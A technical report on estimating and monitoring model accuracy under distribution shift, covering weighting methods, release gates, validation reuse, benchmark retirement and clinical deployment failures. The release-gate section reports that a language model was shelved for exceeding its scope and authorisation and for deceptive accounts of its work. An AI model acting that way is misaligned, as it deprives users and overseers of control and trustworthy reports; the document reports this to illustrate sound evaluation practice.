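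Validation labels are sometimes missing for a reason. A hospital knows the result of a blood test only for patients whose doctors ordered one, and a bank sees repayments only from people to whom it lent money. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for these selective labels and for covariate shift together. They multiply each recorded loss by two factors:

w(x) = [q(x)/p(x)] × [1/π(x)],

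where π(x) is the probability that the original hospital recorded the outcome of a patient with features x.

Suppose half of the original hospital's patients are older, and doctors test 80% of younger patients but only 20% of older ones. A model is wrong about 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. Four fifths of the tested patients are younger, so the measured error is 14%, although the error over all the hospital's patients is 20%. If 70% of patients at the new hospital are older, the error there will be 24%. The formula gives each tested younger patient a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each tested older patient a weight of 1.4/0.2 = 7, which produces the correct 24%.

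Besides the two premises of importance weighting, this requires that every kind of patient has some chance of getting the test, and that the decision to test is unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same recorded features. The last condition fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell but doesn't record that. Ulichney and Coston note that neither this condition nor the unchanged input–label relation can be tested directly from the data.

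The full method also trains a model to predict the loss from a patient's features. It averages the predicted losses over the new hospital's patients, then adds a weighted correction based on the loss model's errors for patients with recorded outcomes. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the loss model and in the weights, so it is small when both errors are small.

Ulichney and Coston first tested the method on intensive-care records from several American hospitals, using real patient features but simulating the outcomes and testing decisions. The method had the least bias at the three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original hospital. Its advantage in overall error was less clear. A method that corrected only for covariate shift did about as well at one hospital, as did a method that corrected only for selective labels at another. At the third, the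 results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

In the next experiment, which used real test results for a blood marker of heart trouble, the model's estimated error at two of the new hospitals was well above the error measured at the original hospital. Nobody knows the results for untested patients, so this experiment cannot establish which figure was closer to the truth. In further simulations, all the methods became more biased as the relation between inputs and labels changed or as an unrecorded factor influenced both testing and outcomes.

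### The model's own confidence

A developer can also estimate accuracy from the probabilities the model gives to its answers. If the model's average confidence on the target scans is 85%, the simplest estimate is 85% accuracy. This estimate is right if the model is calibrated on the target data, but models are often overconfident on unfamiliar data, which makes the estimate too high.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which does not assume that the model's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 validation examples. The developer finds the confidence threshold that exactly 900 of those examples exceed, then counts how many target examples exceed it. If 780 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The estimate is correct if the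 share of target examples below the threshold equals the share the model gets wrong, even if they are not the same examples.

The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Both methods use probabilities recalibrated on validation data. This version of ATC measures confidence by how concentrated the probabilities are on a few classes.

| Target data | Average confidence | ATC |
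|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite land use | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Animals of the same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Animals of subtypes absent from training | 26.1 | 11.4 |

ATC was better in every row, but an error of 11 points on new subtypes could easily change whether a model is released. Garg and colleagues also built a simple example where ATC overestimates accuracy. The model uses one reliable feature and one misleading feature, and the reliable one takes a narrower range of values in the target. ATC is accurate in their example when the only change is in how the misleading feature relates to the label.

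A single correction for all classes can also miss errors that cancel out in validation. Suppose a model predicts "healthy" for 90% of validation scans, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 93%. For the other 10% it predicts "ill", with an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 78%. Overall confidence and accuracy are both 91.5%, so the model looks calibrated. If it predicts "ill" for half of the target scans, and the average confidence and accuracy for each predicted class stay the same, its overall accuracy will be 85.5% but its average confidence will be 77.5%.

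*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calibrates each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. The method can estimate sensitivity and precision as well as accuracy. Li and colleagues report 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. They mainly studied changes in how images were acquired, such as different scanner settings, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the method works on new kinds of patient.

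### Agreement between models

Measuring how often two models give the same answer requires no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies of many neural networks follow a straight line on the probit scale, the agreement rates of pairs of networks follow a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. The agreement line can therefore be used to estimate the accuracy line without labelled target data.

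The developer therefore measures how often pairs of networks agree on validation data and on target data, fits a line to these rates, and uses the line to convert each network's validation accuracy into an estimated target accuracy. If the slope is 0.8 and the intercept −0.2, a network with 90% validation accuracy has an estimated target accuracy of Φ(0.8 × 1.28 − 0.2), or about 80%. The table below uses a more accurate version that also accounts for how often each network agrees with the others on the target data.

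The method works when the agreement rates lie close to a line, which the developer can check without labels. The table gives R² for agreement and the average estimation error in percentage points.

| Target data | R² for agreement | Error, agreement method | Error, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-created ImageNet test set | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite land use | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
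| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, a developer could have told from the low R² not to rely on the estimates. The agreement method was still more accurate than ATC there, though Baek and colleagues could not explain why. The agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks. For other models, such as random forests, the two lines could have different slopes.

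A developer can use checkpoints from a single training run instead of hundreds of separately trained networks. When Baek and colleagues did this, their estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on a re-created CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 on the re-created ImageNet test set.

Networks trained on the same data may also learn the same mistakes, so they can agree and all be wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on the evaluated model's outputs become unreliable under shift, and adds evidence from a large pretrained model to the estimate. A model trained on other data may avoid some of the shared mistakes, but it doesn't have the target's labels either.

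### Why inputs cannot reveal a changed relation

Consider a rule that diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever and in nobody else. As in the earlier flu example, 5% of summer patients have flu, and fever occurs in 80% of people with flu and 10% of people without it. The rule is right for 89.5% of these patients, and 13.5% of them have a fever. The developer then receives unlabelled records from another clinic, where 31% have a fever. At least two explanations fit:

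| Explanation | What stays the same | Accuracy at the new clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Flu is more common, at 30% of patients (label shift) | How often people with and without flu have a fever | 87% |
| Fever is more common for other reasons (covariate shift) | How often people with and without a fever have flu | 77% |

The inputs are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these inputs and the summer data must give the same estimate for both. Importance weighting gives 77%, which is ten points too low if the first explanation is true. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without further assumptions about the model, its target accuracy can be determined only if the labelled source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave just one possible relation between target inputs and labels.

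The relation can also change when the inputs do not. Suppose a new hospital has the same mix of scans as the validation data, but its doctors use a stricter definition of the disease. Of every 1,000 scans, 150 that the model used to get right now count as errors, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. All the importance weights equal 1, the model's confidence is unchanged, and any two models agree just as often as before, so every method in this section would still give an estimate of about 90%.

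Errors in data processing can cause the same confusion. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. In one simulation, more customers really were inactive. In another, a fault replaced the recorded activity of a random half of customers with zero, although their behaviour had not changed. Importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score with an average error of 0.01 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. In the second case, assuming that performance had not changed was more accurate, with an error of 0.09.

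They also tried optimal transport, which pairs each new record with a similar labelled one and assumes that the fault changed the records but not the outcomes. Its error was 0.05 for the fault and 0.41 for the real change in behaviour. A developer can choose between these methods by knowing how the new data were collected, but not from the change in recorded activity alone.

Even a small labelled sample from the target provides evidence that the unlabelled data lack. With 200 randomly chosen scans from the hospital with the stricter definition, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be about three points, enough to distinguish 75% from 90%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. For methods that give a set of possible answers for each input, *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that the number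 of target labels needed also grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, even with full knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs.

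## Repeating validation with every change

A team that retrains its model every week has to decide every week whether to release the new version, often by testing it on the same few thousand labelled examples. The developers learn something about those examples from each decision, and the target conditions may drift away from those the examples represent. The team therefore has to plan how to reuse its validation data and when to replace them.

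### The validation cycle

A different decision threshold should trigger a new validation, just as new data, a new component or a new type of customer does. So should retraining on identical data. Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 checklist of 28 tests based on experience at Google, point out that it often produces a different model. A typical cycle has four steps:

1. The developer submits a change, and software rebuilds the model.
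2. The software scores the new and current versions on a fixed validation set, which allows comparison with earlier versions, and on a refreshed set of recent examples from the target.
3. It compares the two versions on the same examples, overall and within each important group.
4. It checks the results against conditions that the team wrote down beforehand, known as a release gate. Failing any condition blocks the release.

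*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that automates much of this. The user writes the conditions each new version must meet. The system calculates how many labelled examples it needs, passes or fails each version, and asks for new examples once developers have used the old ones too often. The paper distinguishes the team that supplies the examples and sets the conditions from the team that builds the models, although in practice they may be the same people.

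Testing practice is less settled for machine learning than for ordinary software, where a test usually checks for one exact output. In *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025), a study of practitioners, one participant said that best practices were less defined for machine learning, and another said that tests typically measure metrics such as accuracy instead of checking for correct outputs. Breck and colleagues surveyed several dozen teams at Google and found that no test on their list was used by more than 80% of the teams.

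Frequent updates also limit how much checking people can do by hand. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it relies on a growing set of automated evaluations. Experts carry out slower "deep dives" to check that these evaluations measure the right things.

### What blocks a release

Breck and colleagues recommend that an automated system either "bless" or "veto" each model before it reaches real users. The system should catch both sudden drops and slow declines in accuracy, which require different limits. A tight limit on how much accuracy may fall from one version to the next catches sudden drops. But if that limit is 0.5 points, ten releases that each lose 0.4 points will all pass, and accuracy will fall by four points. A fixed minimum accuracy would eventually stop the decline.

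The same two limits can apply to each group of users. Breck and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring a group's error to stay below 5% and to change by no more than 1% from one release to the next. They describe a case where overall accuracy rises by 1% while accuracy for one country drops by 50%. Such problems often occur because part of the training data was lost or arrived late.

Every extra condition also makes it more likely that an acceptable model will fail by chance. If a gate has 20 independent conditions and an acceptable model has a 5% chance of failing each one, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. To limit this, ease.ml/ci divides the permitted chance of error by the number of conditions, which makes each condition more reliable but requires more examples.

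Some results are too uncertain to show whether a new version meets its requirement. Suppose the new version must be more than two points better than the current one, and its measured gain is 2.5 points with a margin of error of one point. The true gain could be above or below two points, so the team has to decide in advance whether such a result counts as a pass or a fail. Renggli and colleagues found that users wanted a fail when any loss of quality would be unacceptable, and a pass when the condition was only meant to catch obvious mistakes.

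In September 2026, a release gate stopped a major language model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in doing tasks without human help. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

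Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about the work it had done (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of both. Greater ability elsewhere did not make up for this, but it could have if OpenAI had averaged all the results into one score. Jain's statement contains no figures, so outsiders cannot tell from it how far the model fell short.

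### Comparing two versions on the same examples

Suppose a classifier is right on 1,800 of 2,000 validation examples and its replacement is right on 1,820. If the team had tested each version on a separate set of 2,000 examples, the gain of one percentage point would have a standard error of 0.93 points and could easily be luck.

On shared examples, only those where the versions disagree affect the comparison. Say they disagree on 60, of which the new version gets 40 right and the old version 20. The standard error of the gain is then

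√((0.03 − 0.01²) / 2,000), or 0.39 points,

where 0.03 is the share of examples on which they disagree and 0.01 is the gain. The gain is now 2.6 times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence that the new version is better on data of this kind.

The team can also save labelling by running both versions on 2,000 unlabelled examples and paying for labels on only the 60 where they disagree. It would learn which version is better but not how accurate either one is, so it would still need a fully labelled sample to check whether either meets a minimum accuracy.

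### Sample sizes under reuse

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of examples needed for a chosen margin of error, whatever the model's true accuracy. For n independent examples, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a permitted chance of error δ gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of one point (ε = 0.01) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious n of about 18,400 examples. If the developer already knows that accuracy is about 90%, the usual normal approximation requires only about 3,500. But Hoeffding's inequality is easy to extend to many models. If all k estimates have to be within the margin at the same time, each is allowed an error probability of δ/k, and n becomes ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

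| Use of the validation set | Models to allow for (k) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 18,400 |
| 32 models fixed in advance | 32 | 35,800 |
| 32 models, each chosen after a pass-or-fail answer on the last | 2³² | 129,000 |

Feedback increases the number of examples needed because it increases the number of models that the developer might end up testing. The first model is fixed. There are two possible second models, one for each answer, then four possible third models, and so on up to a total of about 2³², or 4.3 billion. Any validation set makes some of these models look better than they are, and the answers can lead the developer to them. The set therefore has to be large enough to be accurate for all 4.3 billion. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so this takes just seven times as many examples as a single model does.

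More detailed feedback requires many more examples. If developers see each accuracy to a tenth of a percentage point, there are about 1,000 possible answers instead of two, and the same calculation requires about 1.1 million examples. Collecting a fresh set of 35,800 examples for each of the 32 models would require about the same total.

Renggli and colleagues describe two ways to get back to 35,800: send the results to somebody outside the development team, or tell developers the results but replace the validation set as soon as a model passes. Until a model passes, every result is "fail", so there is only one possible next model at each step and 32 in total. The second method works well for a condition that models rarely meet, such as a ten-point gain, because the team needs a new validation set each time a model passes.

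Limiting how much consecutive versions may differ reduces the number of examples needed even further. Renggli and colleagues wanted to measure the difference in accuracy between two versions to within one percentage point, with 99.99% reliability. Their basic method needed about 642,000 examples for 32 rounds with feedback, but about 67,000 are enough if the versions disagree on at most 10% of examples. That limit is plausible for small updates, since five well-known ImageNet networks from different years differed by no more than 25% in which images they got right.

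The team would also need to label only the examples where the versions disagree. Renggli and colleagues put this at 2,188 labels for each new version, or about three hours' work at five seconds per label. Their calculation covers a single comparison, but with the allowance for 32 rounds of feedback, the same formula gives about 6,800 labels per version.

The system was tested on eight successive versions of a model that detects emotions in text messages, using 5,509 labelled examples. One condition required each new version to be at least two points better than the last. The basic method would have needed 44,268 examples to check this, but 5,509 were enough because the predictions of consecutive versions differed on at most 10% of examples. Under all three sets of conditions tested, the system kept the seventh version and rejected the eighth, in line with their accuracy on the test data.

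### The reusable holdout

Developers usually want to see scores, because "fail" alone gives them little idea of what to fix. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a way to provide scores while limiting what developers learn about the held-out data. Developers never see the held-out set and must get each score through an algorithm called Thresholdout.

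Thresholdout compares a model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training accuracy, which the developer already knew. Otherwise, it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. With a threshold of three percentage points, it returns 91% for a model that scores 91% on the training data and 90% on the held-out data. For a model that scores 97% and 89%, it might return 89.4%. The algorithm also adds random noise to the comparison, which hides the exact threshold. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

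Differential privacy provides this protection by limiting how much the answers can depend on any one example. Replacing one of n held-out examples changes the probability of any series of answers by a factor of at most e^(2B/(σn)), where B is the budget and σ is the noise level. With 10,000 examples, a budget of 10 and a noise level of 0.01, the factor is at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. Developers therefore cannot use the answers to fit a model to the quirks of individual examples.

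The budget still limits how often a search can go wrong. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of "bad" hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. The paper proposes another method for a wider range of hypotheses and suggests using it to confirm findings before publication.

A large network that has memorised its training data will score close to 100% on them, and a held-out set from a different hospital will give a lower accuracy even without overfitting. In either case, the gap between training and held-out accuracy will exceed the threshold on nearly every request, and each of those requests uses up some of the budget. A team can avoid this by using a second labelled sample from the outside hospital in place of the training data in the comparison. Developers can examine this sample but do not train on it.

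### ImageNet and CIFAR-10 rebuilt

These formulas give the worst-case effect of reuse. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to find out how years of reuse had actually affected results. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet set (known as ImageNet-V2), but the models' ranking stayed almost exactly the same.

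Recht and colleagues found that newer models had smaller drops in accuracy on the new test set than older ones. If reuse of the old test set had caused the drops, the newest models should have had the largest, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Suppose an older model scored 70% on the original images and 57% on the new ones, and a later model scored 80% and 69%. The drop would have shrunk from 13 points to 11. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models could not cope with the difference.

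Results on ImageNet suggest that shift can affect accuracy much more than overfitting through reuse of the validation set. ImageNet's evaluation set has 50,000 images, which is enough for Hoeffding's inequality to guarantee a margin of 1.6 points after 32 rounds of pass-or-fail feedback. Accuracy changed by more than 11 points on images gathered in a careful attempt to repeat the original data collection. For a developer with a large validation set, finding examples that resemble the target is probably a better use of effort than guarding against every reuse of the old ones.

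That conclusion is less safe for small validation sets. With 2,000 examples, the guaranteed margin after 32 rounds is eight points, and an automated search can easily run many more rounds. The ImageNet result also concerns natural photographs and models designed for general use. It does not cover deliberate tuning to a benchmark's quirks, which produced large false gains on VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures.

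### Replacing validation data

A validation set gets out of date even if nobody overfits to it, because the target changes. Replacing the examples keeps the set close to the target but breaks the comparison with earlier scores. The solution is to score the current version on the new examples as well, as in this hypothetical case:

| Model | Last year's examples | This year's examples |
|---|---|---|
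| Current version | 90% | 84% |
| New version | 91% | 86% |

The new version scores 86% on this year's examples, two points better than the current version. The current version scored 90% on last year's examples, so changing the examples lowered its score by six points. A team that knew only the 90% and the 86% would think that its model had become four points worse. To separate the two effects, the team has to keep old versions working and run at least one of them whenever it replaces the data.

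The current version's fall from 90% to 84% can help detect drift. Renggli and colleagues point out that this requires keeping the model fixed and changing the examples, whereas their system, ease.ml/ci, keeps the examples fixed and changes the model. They had not built drift detection into it, so a team using it could pass every version on a set that no longer resembled the target.

How often to replace the validation data depends on how quickly performance declines. Breck and colleagues suggest measuring the decline by comparing models of different ages in a small live trial. Before release, a team can estimate it roughly by scoring older models on its newest labelled data. If a model trained a year ago does almost as well as one trained last month, the validation set probably doesn't need replacing soon.

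Old examples still have uses. Once a set has been used for its allotted number of rounds, Renggli and colleagues give it to the developers, who can inspect every mistake. A team can also keep a fixed set to track progress over several years and base its release decisions mainly on the refreshed one. If a new version does better on the fixed set but worse on the refreshed set, the refreshed result is usually more relevant to users, provided the refreshed set is large enough that the difference isn't just noise.

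### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Public benchmarks can stop being useful for reasons that sample-size formulas don't account for. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. Models receive a description of a bug or missing feature and have to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers had checked 1,699 tasks and removed those with apparent faults. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the set.

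One reason was faulty tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name. OpenAI had picked tasks that were hard for models, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the faulty tasks still number about 82, or 16% of the full set. If none of those could be solved from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

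The other reason was leakage. The tasks and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code, so by then a higher score could mean that a model had seen more of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original solution or wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description left out, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to release notes that mentioned that setting.

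OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A new audit then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least ten of the 80.3 percentage points came from broken tasks, because sound tasks can account for at most 70. Some tests accepted incomplete solutions, so the faults could raise scores as well as lower them.

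Changes in how evaluators run a benchmark can also invalidate comparisons over time. Epoch AI, whose results page *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed", runs 484 of the 500 tasks. In February 2026 it made major improvements to its scaffold, the software through which a model works on a task. A model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80.0%, but on the 484 it could score anywhere from 79.3% to 82.6%, depending on which tasks are missing. A developer comparing scores from before and after such a change should rerun the older model.

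### Legal duties after a change

Some laws require a new assessment after certain changes but can exempt changes that developers specify in advance. In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the manufacturer of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration. Under the agency's guidance, a plan for AI software should include a description of the planned changes, the methods for validating them and an assessment of their effects. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Similarly, Article 43 of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. For a system that continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment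 do not count as substantial modifications. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

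## Shifts that appear only in production

A team that validates every new version can still release a model that fails. After a failure, the team should ask whether any data it had, or could have collected, before release would have revealed the problem. If so, a better split, metric or test site may prevent the next failure. If not, more careful validation would not have helped, and the team needs ways to notice failures quickly and limit the harm.

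The start-up that compared ill older men with healthy students would have found its mistake by testing a few dozen samples from healthy older men. A shop that trained a sales forecast in 2019 could not have tested it under lockdown conditions, because nobody had data on shopping during a lockdown. Many cases fall between these two, because the data does not exist yet but a small trial at the new site would produce it.

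### Causes of failure after release

| Cause | Example | What could reveal it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Later events | A pandemic changes what companies order | Nothing directly, though earlier disruptions may give a hint |
| Differences between training and serving software | The live system replaces a missing age with zero, but the training code used the average | Running stored cases through the live software |
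| Workflow | A blood result arrives after the model needs it | A trial at the site |
| People's reactions | Fraudsters learn which payments the model blocks | Simulated attacks, but only for tactics the team thinks of |
| Outcomes that the model changes or hides | An alert leads to treatment that prevents the illness | Very little, because nobody has acted on the model yet |

Leest and colleagues describe several software faults in the pipelines that prepare a model's inputs. A failed join between two tables can remove every customer's age and country, a daily summary can stop refreshing, and an update can switch prices to another currency. A developer can find faults that exist at launch by running the same cases through the live system and the training code and comparing the predictions, but this check cannot reveal a table that will break three months later.

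People also adapt to a model. Fraudsters change their methods, users of language models look for wordings that get around safeguards, and nurses who receive many false alarms may start to ignore true ones.

A useful model can appear to get worse after release because people act on its predictions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, if nobody intervened. A model flags 60 of them and 90 other patients, so its sensitivity is 60% and its precision is 40%. After release, doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of those 60 cases. The hospital's records now show 70 cases, of which the model flagged 30. Its sensitivity appears to be 43% and its precision 20%, although its predictions haven't changed. Acting on predictions can also leave outcomes unobserved. For example, a bank can't see whether the applicants it rejects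 would have repaid their loans.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported.

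The Epic Sepsis Model raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Its threshold was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute reports that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It therefore found 843 cases among roughly 6,900 stays with an alert, or about one in eight.

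Much of the disagreement with Epic was about how to label sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model can predict billing codes well without warning doctors at a useful time.

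The model also used antibiotics as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for the model's poor results. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could gain accuracy by detecting their suspicion. A developer could have checked for this by scoring only the predictions made before the first antibiotic order.

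A hospital could have caught this miss before turning on the alerts by running the same test as the Michigan researchers, who used hospital records and a clinical definition of sepsis. But a test at one hospital would not have shown how well the model would perform at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations of the same model.

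### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital trains the model on local data, and it predicts sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 clinical criteria. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, using scores produced in real time. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

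| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and its precision from 0.07 to 0.14. The new version did better at every site, but the thresholds differ so much that a hospital could easily miss many cases by copying another's. Each hospital can avoid this by using its own past records to choose a threshold.

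The last row of the table is a workflow problem. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore them. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. Counting these patients as missed would lower the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42% (0.60 × 0.699). Before buying a model, a hospital can measure how fast its laboratory returns results, but a table of final test results would not show this.

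The alerts may also have affected the labels. A patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. This would make the new version look more accurate and could exaggerate its lead over the old version, which ran silently and could not influence anyone. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed from historical levels, which suggests that the effect was small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

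A model with a good AUROC may still create too much work for staff. They would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google developed a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) validated such a model on 25,326 gradable images (those clear enough to assess) from Thailand's national screening programme.

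Clinics produce images that are not clear enough for a model. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. They found that the model required better images than clinics with limited resources could produce.

Suppose a model classifies 95% of gradable images correctly but rejects 20% of all images as ungradable. It gives a correct answer for only 76% of patients, and the clinic has to photograph those with rejected images again or refer them to a specialist. The 95% figure is correct, but it covers only gradable images, and the clinic needs to know how the model performs across all its patients.

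A developer could have estimated the rejection rate from a complete set of earlier photographs, including the bad ones, but it would have been much harder to learn from them how rejections would affect nurses' work and patients' experience. Beede and colleagues recommend studying a clinic's routine as well as the system's accuracy before the system is widely used. Such a trial makes it possible to avoid some problems that would otherwise appear only in production.

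Later results from Thailand were encouraging. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study within the national programme, in which 79.2% of the patients the system flagged had the disease, compared with 75.6% of those flagged by specialists who reviewed the images. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is evidence of similar performance rather than an advantage for the system. The paper also concludes that anyone introducing such a system must take local conditions and workflows into account.

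### A maternal-risk model in Nigeria

A model that estimates health risks in pregnancy had an AUROC of 0.964 on internal validation but 0.865 on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study, which appeared in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*.

| Measure | Internal validation | Nigerian records |
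|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 0.957 | 0.745 |

An AUROC of 0.865 would be respectable for many medical models, so a hospital that checked only this figure might have accepted the model. The calibration error is more worrying because predicted risks differed from observed frequencies by about 23 percentage points on average.

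The choice of training data mattered about as much as the move to Nigeria. Models trained on one public source had an AUROC of 0.920 on the Nigerian records, and models trained on another had 0.816. Holding out each source in turn might therefore have given an early warning. The 1,987 duplicate records that the researchers removed from their sources could have caused leakage in a random split.

In the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was only 0.581. The interval is wide (0.430 to 0.732), and some of the fall may come from grouping the women by glucose, since glucose is one of the model's inputs and women with similar levels are harder to tell apart. Whatever the cause, the model flagged two thirds of the women in this group who were not at high risk, and these false alarms would burden a clinic.

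All of these problems were visible in ordinary clinical records, so a developer could have found them before release. A sample of 382 records is too small to give precise subgroup results, but it was enough to show that the internal scores did not hold on outside data.

### Falling uncertainty after COVID-19

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) found that model uncertainty fell in the worst failures, although teams that lack recent labels often monitor it expecting a rise when conditions change.

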